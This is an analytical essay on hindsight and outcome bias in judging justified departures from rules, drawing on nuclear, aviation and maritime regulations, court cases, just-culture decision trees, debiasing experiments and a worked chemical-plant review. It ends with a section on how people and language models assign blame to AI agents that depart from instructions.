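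There was some disagreement about who should approve a departure. A review group set up after Three Mile Island had wanted the regulator's staff to agree to each one. The Commission refused, because there might not be time and the staff on site might not be qualified to judge. Commissioner Gilinsky wanted a senior operator to decide, because he understood that ordinary operators were not trained or tested on the reasons for the specifications. But the NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) explains that more senior managers make the decision if they are available, and that they do not need an operator's licence. A manager may therefore know less about the specifications than the person asking for approval.

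Rule 2 of the international collision regulations puts ship's officers in Dekker's double bind, because they can be faulted both for departing from the rules and for failing to. In the version in the Irish Statute Book, Rule 2(b) requires sailors to consider special circumstances that may make a departure "necessary to avoid immediate danger". Under Rule 2(a), the regulations do not excuse anyone for neglecting a precaution that ordinary seamanship requires, so an officer who keeps to the rules and hits a ship that an obvious turn would have avoided cannot use compliance as a defence.

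| | Pilots (14 CFR 91.3) | Nuclear plants (10 CFR 50.54) | Ships (collision Rule 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | An in-flight emergency requiring immediate action | An emergency in which the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety | Immediate danger |
| Options within the rules | Not mentioned, but the departure may go only as far as the emergency requires | No adequate one is immediately apparent | The departure must be necessary |
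| Approval | None | A licensed senior operator or someone more senior | None |
| Later report | In writing, if the FAA asks | To the regulator within an hour, then in writing | None in Rule 2 |

None of these conditions depends on how the departure turns out, but some of the wording makes it easier for a reviewer to judge by the outcome anyway. "Immediately apparent" limits the reviewer to what the operators could see. "Necessary" is more ambiguous, because a reviewer who learns that the other ship would have passed clear may decide that a turn was unnecessary, even if it looked essential from the bridge. The rule for airline captains avoids this by referring to what the captain considers necessary, though it could also protect a captain whose opinion was foolish.

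Another advantage of prior approval is that the person who approves a departure can later testify to what the control room knew before anyone learned the result. If the chemical plant had a rule like the nuclear one, the operator would have had to call a supervisor, which takes seconds. Skipping the valve check would meet the rule's conditions if delay carried a 10% risk, because sending the colleague would not protect the vessel adequately, but not if the risk were 0.5%.

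Reviewers still have a lot of discretion. The NRC said it would penalise a departure only if it was unreasonable given all the relevant circumstances of the emergency, and accepted that it would not agree with every decision a plant made. *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1982) records that Commissioner Roberts also wanted enforcement staff to consider those circumstances carefully. Yet the Commission admitted that its draft gave plants little guidance on which situations qualified and gave enforcement staff no standards for judging them.

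### Courts and hindsight

In 1984 Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, felt an insulin reaction coming on and asked a friend to drive him to a shop for orange juice. He saw a long queue and hurried out. A police officer, Connor, found this suspicious and stopped the car. Other officers arrived and handcuffed Graham, who suffered a broken foot and other injuries. The police released him when they learned that nothing had happened in the shop.

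In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that courts must judge police force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, "rather than with the 20/20 vision of hindsight". The innocence of Graham, the man police had used force against, therefore could not settle the case. Courts should consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or trying to escape. The officer's motives, good or bad, do not count.

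Courts also have to decide how far back to look before the decision. Some had considered only the moment when the officer was in danger. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), in which an officer jumped onto the doorsill of a car as it began to pull away and then shot the driver. It told courts to consider the events leading up to the shooting as well. The same issue can arise in a control room. An operator who has no time to check a valve may make a sound choice in the last minute, but may be short of time because they ignored an earlier alarm.

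Company directors have stronger protection under the business judgment rule. Delaware courts presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless the person suing rebuts this presumption, the court will not ask whether the decision was wise, however much money it lost.

Under the rule, a court can also fault a careless decision that seemed to turn out well. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union approved the sale of the company after a meeting of about two hours, at a price well above the market price of its shares. The Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent because they had not informed themselves about the company's value. Standards based on how people reached a decision work better for planned departures, such as the use of buckets at Tokaimura, than for emergencies, when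 nobody has time for a proper inquiry.

In the English case *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the Court of Appeal judged an anaesthetist by what doctors knew at the time of the accident. Two men had become paralysed after spinal anaesthetics in 1947. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, which the court concluded had seeped in through invisible cracks. Doctors did not generally know of this danger until 1951. The court cleared the anaesthetist, and Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at the accident "with 1954 spectacles".

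Under the Scottish case *Hunter v Hanley* (1955), a patient who claims that a doctor was negligent in departing from normal practice must prove that a normal practice existed, that the doctor did not follow it, and that no doctor of ordinary skill taking ordinary care would have done the same. A departure alone is therefore not negligence. Under the English test from *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept the conduct, and *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis. Courts generally treat a written guideline as evidence of normal practice, so a doctor with a good reason to depart from it can still win.

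According to an aviation industry guide that Dekker quotes, negligence requires harm as well as a failure to take reasonable care. Even a court that applies these tests perfectly will therefore see only some of the bad decisions.

### Reason's decision tree

Employers who want a similar standard for discipline often use Reason's decision tree, or a version of it. The assessor takes an unsafe act and works through these questions:

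1. Did the person intend both the act and its consequences? If so, the case is one of sabotage or something similar.
2. Had the person taken an unauthorised substance? If so, the assessor considers whether a medical condition mitigates this.
3. Did the person knowingly violate safe operating procedures? If so, the assessor asks whether the procedures were available, workable, intelligible and correct. If they were, the act is a "possible reckless violation". If not, it is a "system-induced violation".
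4. If there was no knowing violation, does the act pass the substitution test? If it fails, the assessor looks for deficiencies in training, selection or experience. These make it a system-induced error, and without them it is a possible negligent error.
5. If the act passes, does the person have a history of unsafe acts? The error is blameless either way, but a history suggests a need for training or counselling.

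To apply the substitution test, the assessor can ask the person's peers whether they could be sure they would not have done the same thing in the same circumstances. Schuit and Scott, in *Perceptions of Just Culture Between Pilots and Managers*, give a stricter version, in which someone with the same training, competence and experience *would* have done exactly the same. The two versions can give different results when peers disagree. If 40% of operators would have skipped the valve check, an operator who skipped it passes the first version, because a peer might have done the same, but arguably fails the second, because most peers would not have. Some airlines have added a routine test (has such an event happened before?) and an effectiveness test (would discipline make anyone safer?).

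Suppose an assessor at the chemical plant receives a file on the operator who skipped the check. The file gives the 2% chance of a faulty panel and the 10% risk from delay, and covers events only up to the moment the operator reached for the pump. The operator meant to skip the check but not to damage anything, and had taken no drugs. The operator knew what the checklist required, so the violation was knowing. The checklist was available and understandable, and the colleague could have made the walk.

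The verdict then depends on whether the checklist was right for this emergency. Following it carried five times the risk of a burst, so it was wrong, and the assessor should call the act a system-induced violation. If the delay had carried a risk of only 0.5%, the checklist would have been right and the act would be a possible reckless violation. The assessor can reach either verdict without knowing what happened to the vessel.

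If the assessor also learns that the valve was open and the vessel burst, they may conclude that the checklist was correct after all, since the check would have revealed the open valve. They may then judge the same act reckless. The tree allows this because it doesn't specify whether "correct" means correct given the odds at the time or correct as things turned out. An employer could fix the problem by rewriting the question to ask whether the procedure was the safest course on the information available at the time.

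The assessor never reached the substitution test in this example, because Reason applies it only when there was no knowing violation. This is a significant gap, because peers would be well placed to judge whether the checklist suited the emergency, and their opinion could help distinguish a sensible departure from a reckless one.

European aviation law has a similar difficulty with deliberate departures. EU Regulation 376/2014 defines a just culture as one in which front-line staff are not punished for actions, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but in which gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. Read literally, "wilful violations" includes every deliberate departure, even one that reduced the risk. A foreword from Romania's air navigation service in EUROCONTROL's *Just Culture…Revisited* (2023) also describes individuals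 as accountable if they knowingly violate safety procedures. Being accountable might mean only having to explain the decision, but an operator deciding whether to skip a check cannot be sure of that.

Under the regulation's detailed provisions, employers may not penalise staff on the basis of occurrence reports except in two situations. One is wilful misconduct. The other is a severe disregard of an obvious risk, combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility, that either causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises aviation safety. Staff can therefore be penalised even when no harm results. But an assessor still has to decide whether a risk was obvious and whether damage was foreseeable, and these are the judgements that hindsight bias distorts most directly.

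### Whether judges can do it

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested whether people can judge a precaution fairly after an accident. Their participants considered a city that could pay someone to watch a drawbridge in winter to prevent a flood. Some decided in advance whether the city should pay. Others learned that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, and decided whether it had been negligent. Both groups were to treat the precaution as necessary if the chance of a flood was more than 10%. In advance, 24% thought the city should pay, but after the flood, 57% found it negligent. A warning about hindsight made no significant difference.

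In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) tested 167 American federal magistrate judges. The judges read about a lawsuit and one of three rulings that an appeals court had supposedly made in it, then said which of the three had been most likely beforehand. About four in five of those told that the appeals court had upheld the original decision chose that ruling, compared with fewer than half of those told of either other ruling. The judges showed hindsight bias, but they were predicting a court's ruling, not deciding whether anyone was at fault.

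Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan (2016) recruited 84 German judges at training courses and gave them a criminal case either with or without its outcome, according to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*. Judges who knew about the harm considered it more foreseeable, and so found negligence more often. They evidently expected the defendant to have foreseen as much as they now believed they would have themselves.

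The judges averaged 31 years of age and had one to eight years' trial experience, so the result may not hold for senior judges. Oeberst and Goeckenjan also asked whether harm of some general kind was foreseeable, and knowing the outcome did not significantly change the answers. They suspect the question was too vague, because judges who knew the outcome would have thought of that particular harm while the others had to guess. Splitting a German negligence trial to prevent bias by hiding the harm from the court seems impossible, because negligence offences there require proof that the defendant caused a foreseeable harm.

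In a more encouraging study, *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski asked American judges whether the police had probable cause for a search, meaning good enough reason to carry it out. Judges who knew that the search had uncovered evidence of a crime gave much the same answers as judges who ruled before any search. A plausible reason is that courts have detailed rules about probable cause, so judges need to rely less on their own impression of what was foreseeable. If so, an employer might do better to write specific conditions, like those for nuclear plants, than to tell managers to be reasonable and avoid hindsight.

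### Dekker's question about who draws the line

Dekker argues that no standard can solve the problem by itself, because people create culpability afterwards, by choosing one way of describing what happened, rather than finding it in the act. He discusses a British heart surgeon in New Zealand who was charged with manslaughter after three patients died during or just after his operations. The deaths could also be described as a result of poor checks on doctors who move between countries, or of the lack of regular skills tests like those for pilots. The hospital had also given him medical students as assistants instead of regular junior staff. Each description leads to a different remedy, and only describing the deaths as a crime leads to punishment.

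Dekker makes the same argument about the questions in Reason's tree. Somebody has to decide what the person intended, and training that looks deficient to one assessor may look normal to another. So he thinks who draws the line matters more than where it is. A European directive from 2003 barred states from prosecuting people who reported incidents, except for gross negligence, but each state's own courts decided what counted as gross.

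Dekker considers several alternatives to leaving the decision to prosecutors and courts, but finds none of them perfect. Some countries have a judge of instruction, who reviews a prosecutor's case before it can proceed. Others place the prosecutor inside the aviation regulator, which gives the prosecutor knowledge of the industry, but the regulator may have contributed to the incident and want to blame an individual. Professional boards also have expertise but may sacrifice a colleague to protect the profession's reputation. The choice affects safety as well as fairness. Dekker cites a report that incident reporting fell by half after the prosecution of air traffic controllers over a near miss.

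The chemical plant example partly supports Dekker, since the verdict changed with the assessor's reading of one word, but it also shows the limits of his argument. Given the 2% and the 10%, an assessor who calls skipping the check the more dangerous choice has made an arithmetic error, regardless of who gave that assessor the authority to decide. People may construct judgements of blame, but they can still be right or wrong about the facts behind them. Dekker says that such judgements are possible and that he does not aim to exonerate individuals. He mainly disputes the assumption that a clear line is enough.

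Some evidence suggests that people's views of the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour depend on their role. Schuit and Scott interviewed seven managers from three airlines and ten pilots from one. Only two of the pilots found the line clear. Most considered standard procedures a good guide but saw grey areas, such as in interpreting the weather. Eight pilots said that discipline often depended on which manager decided it. Two managers thought pilots misjudged the discipline because confidentiality prevented the company from explaining its reasons. All ten pilots expected more consequences to reduce reporting, whereas four of the seven managers thought they would not if the system was transparent.

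Schuit and Scott also asked the interviewees to apply Reason's tree to an incident they knew about. Everyone struggled except two managers who already used a similar chart. One pilot objected that it is easy to judge in hindsight and very hard to imagine a crew's frame of mind. There were only a few interviews, but a larger survey also found that pilots and managers saw culpability decisions differently.

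In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Sidney Dekker, MA, MSc, PhD* (2013), Dekker describes research by Terry von Thaden in American hospitals. It found that doctors typically considered the results of just-culture procedures fair, while nurses typically considered them unfair. The hospitals may have treated nurses worse, or the two groups may have judged similar treatment differently. Either way, an employer that asks only senior staff whether its system is fair is likely to get a favourable answer.

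Dekker's interviewer, the physician Robert Wachter, objected that organisations still need answers about culpability. He asked what a hospital should do about a surgeon who refuses to use a safety checklist, or staff who repeatedly fail to clean their hands. Dekker replied that he would consider punishment only as a last resort, once the hospital had ruled out every reasonable explanation in its own systems. Wachter worried that staff could then always excuse themselves by pointing to some remaining imperfection in those systems. Even on Dekker's approach, someone eventually has to decide when the hospital has done enough and the surgeon is at fault.

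Dekker advises involving more people in drawing the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. A panel judging a surgeon, for example, should include an operating-theatre nurse, who sees different things and has a different place in the hierarchy. This could reduce the influence of rank and bring in knowledge that managers lack. But adding a nurse will not remove hindsight if everyone on the panel knows that the patient died.

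## Trials of ways to keep the result out of the judgement

If a panel knows that a patient died, the hospital can ask its members to ignore the death or give them information that reduces its influence on their judgement. For future cases, the hospital can choose panel members who do not know the outcome. Researchers have tested versions of all three approaches, mostly on volunteers reading written cases. Asking people to ignore the outcome has worked least well.

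### Supplying the odds or the other ending

Kneer and Skoczeń tested three remedies using their story about the strawberry farmer who spends her flood-protection money on kitchens. Each participant judged one farmer, with one actual outcome.

- Estimating the risk first: 175 people estimated the chance of a flood before they learned whether one had happened. They then estimated it again and judged the farmer.
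- Considering the other ending: some of 321 people read two possible endings, one dry and one with a fatal flood, and then learned which had happened. The rest read only the real ending.
- Hearing from an expert: 169 people read that the case had gone to court, where an expert witness put the chance of a flood that year at 5%.

They repeated the tests with a story about a man who tries out a repaired car by speeding through an intersection on a normally deserted highway. In one ending he meets nobody, and in the other he hits another car and injures the driver. The table shows d, here the size of the gap between judgements after the two endings.

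| Judgement | No remedy | Estimating the risk first | Considering the other ending | Hearing from an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer's blame | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Farmer's punishment | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Driver's blame | 0.52 | 0.68 | Not significant | 0.40 |
| Driver's punishment | 1.45 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.12 |

Estimating the risk before learning the result helped least. Across both stories, it made the result matter less for punishment, but not significantly less for blame or negligence. People who had written down an estimate could still give a higher one after learning of the flood, and some evidently did.

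The expert's figure almost eliminated the effect of the flood on perceived risk, reducing d from 0.66 to 0.10. The effect on negligence was no longer significant either. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that this remedy worked best. That is true for estimates of risk, but having participants consider the other ending, which doesn't require an expert, did better in three of the table's four rows.

The test of the expert also had a flaw. Participants who read the ending without a flood were told that the farmer had still ended up in court. This may have made her look worse, which would narrow the gap between the two groups' judgements without making anyone fairer to the farmer whose workers died. More than half of the participants still put the risk above 5% after the expert had stated that figure.

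An expert can also be wrong. If a consultant tells the chemical plant's investigators that the panel was faulty 15% of the time, they may all accept a figure that is far too high. Kneer and Skoczeń warn that courts need to choose such experts carefully because their figures have so much influence. The plant could reduce this risk by asking an engineer who has not heard about the burst to calculate the fault rate from the old maintenance records.

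### Warnings and instructions

In the drawbridge experiment reported in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) had a judge warn some of the mock jurors. Before the witnesses spoke, the judge asked these jurors to consider how events could have turned out differently. At the end, the judge reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways the flood might not have happened. Of the 25 jurors who heard the warnings, 14 found the city negligent, compared with 15 of the 26 who heard no warnings.

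These groups are small, but they hardly differ. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that the earlier experiments in which this approach worked made people give reasons for other outcomes or list facts that supported them. Their own jurors only had to imagine other outcomes, and may not have done so. Kneer and Skoczeń avoided that problem by writing the other ending themselves.

The wording of an instruction can matter. *Debiasing the Outcome Effect* (Clarkson et al., 2002) tested instructions for people evaluating an auditor accused of negligence. A simple warning about the influence of outcomes was only weakly effective, but two stronger instructions reduced the effect significantly. One stressed that using the outcome was an error, and the other stressed how serious the evaluation was. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) quotes a strong version, which told jurors that they had information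 the auditors had lacked, such as news of a deepening recession, and that using it was "certainly inappropriate and unfair". But in a patent experiment, a plain instruction to avoid hindsight had no effect.

Conklin suspects that most warnings come too late, after people have learned the facts. He gave 132 Americans one of two cases, about either a speaker at a political rally whose supporters then killed two congressmen or a student whose fake burglary gave an elderly man a heart attack. Before reading the case, half read a warning that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of things they know have happened. On average, those who read the warning put the likelihood of injury at 41.9%, and the others put it at 56.0%.

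This is a large difference for a few sentences of text. However, everyone in the experiment who estimated the risk knew about the injury, so there is no estimate made without that knowledge to compare theirs with. The warning practically told people to give a lower number, and they may have lowered it too little or too much. Timing also can't fully explain the earlier failures, because Kamin and Rachlinski's judge gave the first warning before any testimony, although the jurors had already heard about the flood.

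Remedies have had mixed results with professionals too. In *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions*, Anderson, Jennings and colleagues (1997) tested two remedies on 157 American state judges. One brought the judges' ratings of an auditor close to those of judges who did not know the outcome. The other, getting the judges to think of alternative outcomes, made no difference, according to Conklin.

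In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) found that evaluators rewarded auditors whose questions about a client's accounts uncovered a misstatement and penalised those whose equally appropriate questions uncovered nothing. The researchers also tried a remedy, but it did not work. Brown and Millar (2023) had more success in *A Matter of Perspective*, where perspective-taking improved evaluations of auditors' performance.

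Walmsley and Gilbey (2017), in *Debiasing visual pilots' weather-related decision making*, taught pilots to consider the alternative when deciding whether to continue into worsening weather. The training was meant to reduce anchoring, which is staying too close to a first piece of information, and confirmation bias, which is favouring evidence for what one already believes. It reduced neither, although the study had enough participants to detect a worthwhile effect. These biases differ from hindsight and outcome bias, so considering another ending might still help pilots judge a colleague more fairly. But the result is a reason to test the technique on pilots before relying on its success elsewhere.

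### Withholding the result

Some lawyers want courts to split, or bifurcate, negligence trials. The jury would first decide whether the defendant's conduct was negligent, and would learn how badly the plaintiff was hurt only if it found negligence. In an article for The Jury Expert, Matt Groebe describes two experiments that tested this with the drawbridge case.

In the first experiment, 41% of students who judged the precaution in advance wanted the town to require a bridge operator. After the flood, 95% of mock jurors who knew the full damage found the city liable, compared with 54% of those who knew there had been a flood but not how severe it was. Groebe concludes that bifurcation essentially eliminated hindsight bias, because the difference between 41% and 54% was not statistically significant. That conclusion is too strong without the sample sizes, because a small experiment could easily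 miss a real difference of 13 points. The 95% is also surprisingly high, since only 58% of the unwarned jurors in Kamin and Rachlinski's original experiment found the city negligent. Bifurcation might have had much less bias to correct in that experiment.

Groebe's three groups did not differ significantly in their estimates of the probability of a flood. Hiding the damage therefore seems to have changed their judgements of negligence more than those estimates.

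Splitting a decision can also help when one part of it is a penalty. In *Separating Compensatory and Punitive Damage Award Decisions by Trial Bifurcation* (Adams and Bourgeois, 2006), 59 mock juries decided a product liability case. When juries decided compensation separately from punitive damages, their compensation awards varied less and were less often extremely high. An employer could similarly judge whether a decision was sound before discussing what to do about the person who made it.

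Outcome-blind review goes further than a split trial because the reviewers do not know whether harm occurred. In Plaum and colleagues' study, the doctors who were not told how a case ended showed that people can readily rate a case this way, but the study did not test a whole review system in a working hospital.

In *The relationship of the outcome and procedural fairness* (Tyler, 1996), participants rated the fairness of a decision-making procedure either before or after they learned its outcome. Knowing the outcome did not change what they meant by a fair procedure, but it made them give fairness less weight when they evaluated the decision maker. A reviewer could likewise give an operator full marks for method, then hear about a burst vessel and decide that method hardly matters. Reviewers should therefore record an overall verdict, as well as marks for each part of the decision, before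 they learn the result.

### Comparing cases and writing criteria in advance

Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming the outcome bias*, asked participants to evaluate someone with fair intentions whose actions turned out badly, someone with selfish intentions whose actions turned out well, or both together. The researchers expected the comparison to draw attention to intentions, but participants who saw both people gave more weight to the outcomes than those who saw only one. Emphasising the intentions before revealing the outcomes helped to correct this.

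Questions about other work by Francesca Gino, one of the four authors, led her co-authors to record who had handled the data in their joint papers. Many Co-Authors, which publishes their answers, reports that she was not involved in collecting data for any of these experiments.

The finding seems to contradict Kneer and Skoczeń, whose participants were fairer when they read both flood stories. But those stories differed only in their endings, whereas Sezer and colleagues' characters differed in both intention and outcome, and outcomes may be easier to compare than intentions. A manager will probably learn little about either decision by comparing an operator who skipped the check and burst a vessel with one who followed the checklist and didn't burst one. Comparing the first operator with others who skipped the check under similar conditions without bursting a vessel would be more useful.

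Employers can also write down in advance what they will look for. *When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes* (Ferguson, 2025) compared coaches' ratings of professional footballers after narrow wins and narrow losses. Coaches sharply lowered their ratings after narrow losses, and player turnover tripled. The bias was weaker when coaches had more complete objective measures of how a player had performed.

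A precise rule does not keep hindsight out of a judgement if reviewers have to estimate the number it depends on. Kamin and Rachlinski's jurors had an exact 10% threshold, but hindsight still influenced their verdicts because they had to estimate the chance of a flood themselves. The plant should prefer criteria that a reviewer can check in a log, such as whether the operator read the panel, called a supervisor or knew how long the valve check would take.

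### Making lucky escapes visible

Most of these remedies address harshness after a bad result. Near misses need a different correction, because people tend to treat them as successes. *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) tested subtle messages that promoted accountability, the importance of the project or aversion to risk. In three studies, the messages made business students and NASA managers and contractors examine near misses more critically.

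A later paper, *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* (2016), uses a database of anomaly reports from unmanned NASA missions. Staff reported more near misses when the organisation's safety climate was stronger and when more was at stake in the project. The records alone cannot prove that either factor caused the extra reports, because important missions may also have more people looking for problems. In follow-up laboratory experiments, both factors made people more likely to tell a near miss from a success, which supports the causal explanation.

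These studies suggest that a manager can get people to examine a good result more closely without hiding it. They do not show that the same messages would make anyone fairer to an operator whose vessel burst, and a message about accountability could even make a reviewer harsher.

### An outcome-blind review of the skipped valve check

The chemical plant could combine the more promising remedies in one review. The details below are invented.

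1. Cut the file at the moment of decision. A safety officer who will not vote collects everything the operator could have seen or read by 02:14, when the operator reached for the pump. This includes the temperatures, the panel reading, the maintenance records and the checklist. The officer removes the title "Reactor 2 burst" and a statement from the next morning in which a colleague calls the panel useless.
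2. Mix in cases that ended well. The officer searches the pump logs for other emergencies and prepares seven more files in the same format. In some the operator skipped the check, and in others the operator sent a colleague. The reviewers do not know how many of the eight cases ended badly.
3. State both risks. Five reviewers from another site work alone. For each file, they write down the chance of a burst if the operator skips the check and the chance if the operator sends the colleague.
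4. Record the verdict. Each reviewer calls the decision sound or unsound, recommends a response on a scale from dismissal to commendation, and signs the form.
5. Reveal the ending. A reviewer who wants to change a verdict must name the new fact and explain what it shows about what the operator knew or should have known at 02:14.

Four of the reviewers put the risk of skipping the check at 2% or 3% and the risk of waiting at between 8% and 12%, and they call the decision sound. The fifth puts the risks at 5% and 4% and calls it unsound. The disagreement is about engineering, so the officer asks a process engineer who has not heard about the burst to calculate how quickly the vessel would overheat. The engineer puts the risk of waiting at about 10%, and the fifth reviewer changes the verdict before any of the reviewers learns the outcome.

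The officer then reveals that the valve was open and the vessel burst. One reviewer now thinks the 2% estimate of the panel's fault rate was much too low. But that estimate came from 10 faults in 500 inspections, and one more fault raises it only to 2.2%. Skipping the check is still much safer than waiting, so the verdict does not change.

Another reviewer has a better reason to reconsider. After the burst, investigators found that a flow meter next to the panel had shown coolant escaping through the drain for six minutes. The officer had left the meter out of the file because nobody had thought of it. If the operator could reasonably have been expected to look at the meter, the risk of skipping the check was far higher than 2%, and the decision may have been careless.

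The plant should then check the same meter in the other cases. If two operators whose vessels survived also ignored a warning on it, their decisions deserve the same criticism. Without this check, only the operator whose vessel burst faces the closer inspection.

### Where the method breaks down

The first difficulty is that cases usually reach a review because they caused harm. Reviewers who see only accident files know how each case ended, even if the officer removes the outcome from the file. Adding cases that caused no harm helps, if the plant can find them, but the verdicts on those cases must also have real consequences. If the plant includes the other seven files only to disguise the accident file, the operator whose vessel burst is still the only one who can lose a job.

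Reviewers who aren't told the result can also guess it, and one who suspects a disaster may judge much like one who knows about it. In Groebe's second experiment, all the mock jurors read a version of the drawbridge case that left out the extent of the damage. Some first read about a flood that did little harm, then described the most likely damage to the plaintiff's shop. Others read about the severe floods in Nashville, then described the worst damage they could imagine. In the first group, 52% found the city liable, compared with 76% in the second.

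Conklin notes that even in a split trial the jury may see the plaintiff in a wheelchair. At a small plant, everyone will soon hear about the burst, so the example uses reviewers from another site. The officer can test the blinding by asking reviewers to guess how each case ended after they have signed their verdicts. If they nearly always identify the burst, the plant should not describe the review as blind. Reviewers should also explain their guesses, because some will guess correctly from how dangerous the decision looked rather than from knowledge of the outcome.

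Much of an investigation file is written after the result is known. An accident may produce hundreds of pages and a dozen interviews, while an uneventful shift leaves a few lines in a log. Cutting the file at 02:14 removes later events, but investigators still chose what to collect after they knew the result, and witnesses who know about a burst may remember the panel as less reliable than it seemed that night. Recordings and automatic logs are less exposed to hindsight, but they can't show why the operator trusted the panel, and the operator's own account also comes after the burst. Prior approval, as nuclear plants require, would help by putting the operator's reasons on record beforehand.

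Finally, some results carry information reviewers need. The flow meter came to light only because the vessel burst, and Bayes' rule sometimes justifies a less favourable view of a decision after it fails. Grenier and colleagues found that most remedies made people too lenient when an auditor was probably negligent. They also designed one that reduced both kinds of error, if evaluators received it early. In *The outcome effect*, a review of this research, Mertins, Salbador and Long (2013) call for ways to help evaluators use the relevant information in outcomes without misusing the rest. Revealing the result after the verdict is one attempt at this, but it depends on reviewers being honest about why they changed their minds.

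The plant can learn from a result without using it to judge the operator, though experienced managers may still object that ignoring the result means refusing to learn from it. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight bias*, say that people easily confuse the bias with learning from experience, and that the difference lies in when someone draws the conclusion. The plant can use what it learned from the burst to decide to replace the panel and add the flow meter to the checklist, but the operator had to decide at 02:14, without that knowledge.

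## Judging AI systems that depart from instructions

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by running code, searching databases and operating other software. It works from written instructions and sometimes departs from them. Companies increasingly use another language model to judge whether a departure was justified. Unlike accident investigators, reviewers of an agent can put it back in the same situation and let it decide again.

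### How people blame AI systems

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American volunteers about a crime in which a hacker breaks into bank accounts and customers lose money. In some versions a person gives the order and an AI system does the hacking, while in others they swap roles. The order is either to make money by hacking bank accounts or only to make money, in which case the recipient decides to hack. The table gives the average blame for the hacker, from 0 to 100.

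| Who did the hacking | The order was to hack | The order was only to make money |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 47 | 74 |
| Human | 87 | 94 |

People blamed the human more than the AI system for the same act. Being under orders lowered the AI system's blame by about 26 points, but the human's by only 7. Carro and Lagnado attribute this difference to people thinking that an AI system has less freedom to refuse. The blame ratings for the human were also close to the top of the scale, which left less room for a difference.

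The way the story described the AI system also affected how much blame other people received. When the story split the system into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out, blame for the user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28. Adding a developer who had neglected security testing also reduced the user's blame, but made little difference to the AI's. An incident report that lists every component and supplier may therefore make the user look less responsible, even if the user did the same thing.

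Every version of the experiment ends with stolen money, so it can't show how much the result contributed to the blame. The AI system also never disobeys its user. *When Robots Say No* (2025) comes closer, with stories in which a person gives a robot an unsafe command and the robot complies, refuses out of concern for people, or proposes something safer. Participants rated how much they blamed and trusted the robot. The researchers related blame to the type of response and the risk, not to whether the story ended well. Neither experiment varies both whether the AI system disobeys and whether the result is good, so they don't show whether people would praise an AI system for a lucky departure as readily as they might praise a colleague.

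An older finding suggests that people might expect such departures. According to Carro and Lagnado, Malle and colleagues found in 2015 that people blamed robots more than humans for not making the utilitarian choice in a moral dilemma, the one with the best overall consequences. If people expect a machine to calculate consequences, they may blame it for following a rule when breaking the rule would have saved lives. An AI agent would then also face Dekker's double bind.

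When several AI systems are involved, people may also correct the wrong one. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) analysed the moves of 26 people in a naval battle game. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend the player's ships, and another how many to send to attack. Scores depended mostly on the timing of the defence, and players did best if they held their aircraft back and sent them out gradually. Yet after a bad game, players often kept the same defensive strategy and delayed their attacks instead.

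Parakh and Feigh infer that players had misidentified the cause of the loss. The sample is small, and players may have had other reasons for attacking later. But it was hard to learn from results in this game, because the researchers paired their poorly trained advisers with the easy games and their fully trained advisers with the harder ones. Players therefore tended to score better with worse advisers, and a player who judged the advisers by the score could easily have come to trust the wrong ones.

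### How language models judge by results

Outcome effects in early language models were mostly far larger than in people. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (2023), Almeida, Nunes and colleagues gave four models Kneer and Skoczeń's story about the strawberry farmer. In each of about 100 runs per model, the model estimated the risk of a flood, learned whether one had happened and then judged the farmer. The outcome changed every kind of judgement in GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, with effect sizes (d) between 1.43 and 5.97, compared with at most 0.83 in people.

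Some of this difference arises because the models' answers varied only about half as much as people's, which would roughly double d even if the gap between the averages were the same. That could explain the smallest of the models' effects but not the largest.

When GPT-4 read both endings, its ratings of risk and negligence no longer differed significantly, though it still gave the unlucky farmer more blame and punishment. People show a similar pattern. But in Claude 2.1 the effect on blame grew from 4.47 to 6.37, so a remedy that works on people may fail on a model. All four models are now obsolete, and the result is mainly a reason to test each new model.

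Results can also change how a model divides responsibility between itself and a partner. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) paired 800 agents in a game that people had played before. Each partner chose how far to venture towards larger rewards and a greater risk of attack by a predator. The pair went to the midpoint of the two choices and shared the result. Each partner then rated its own share of the credit or blame.

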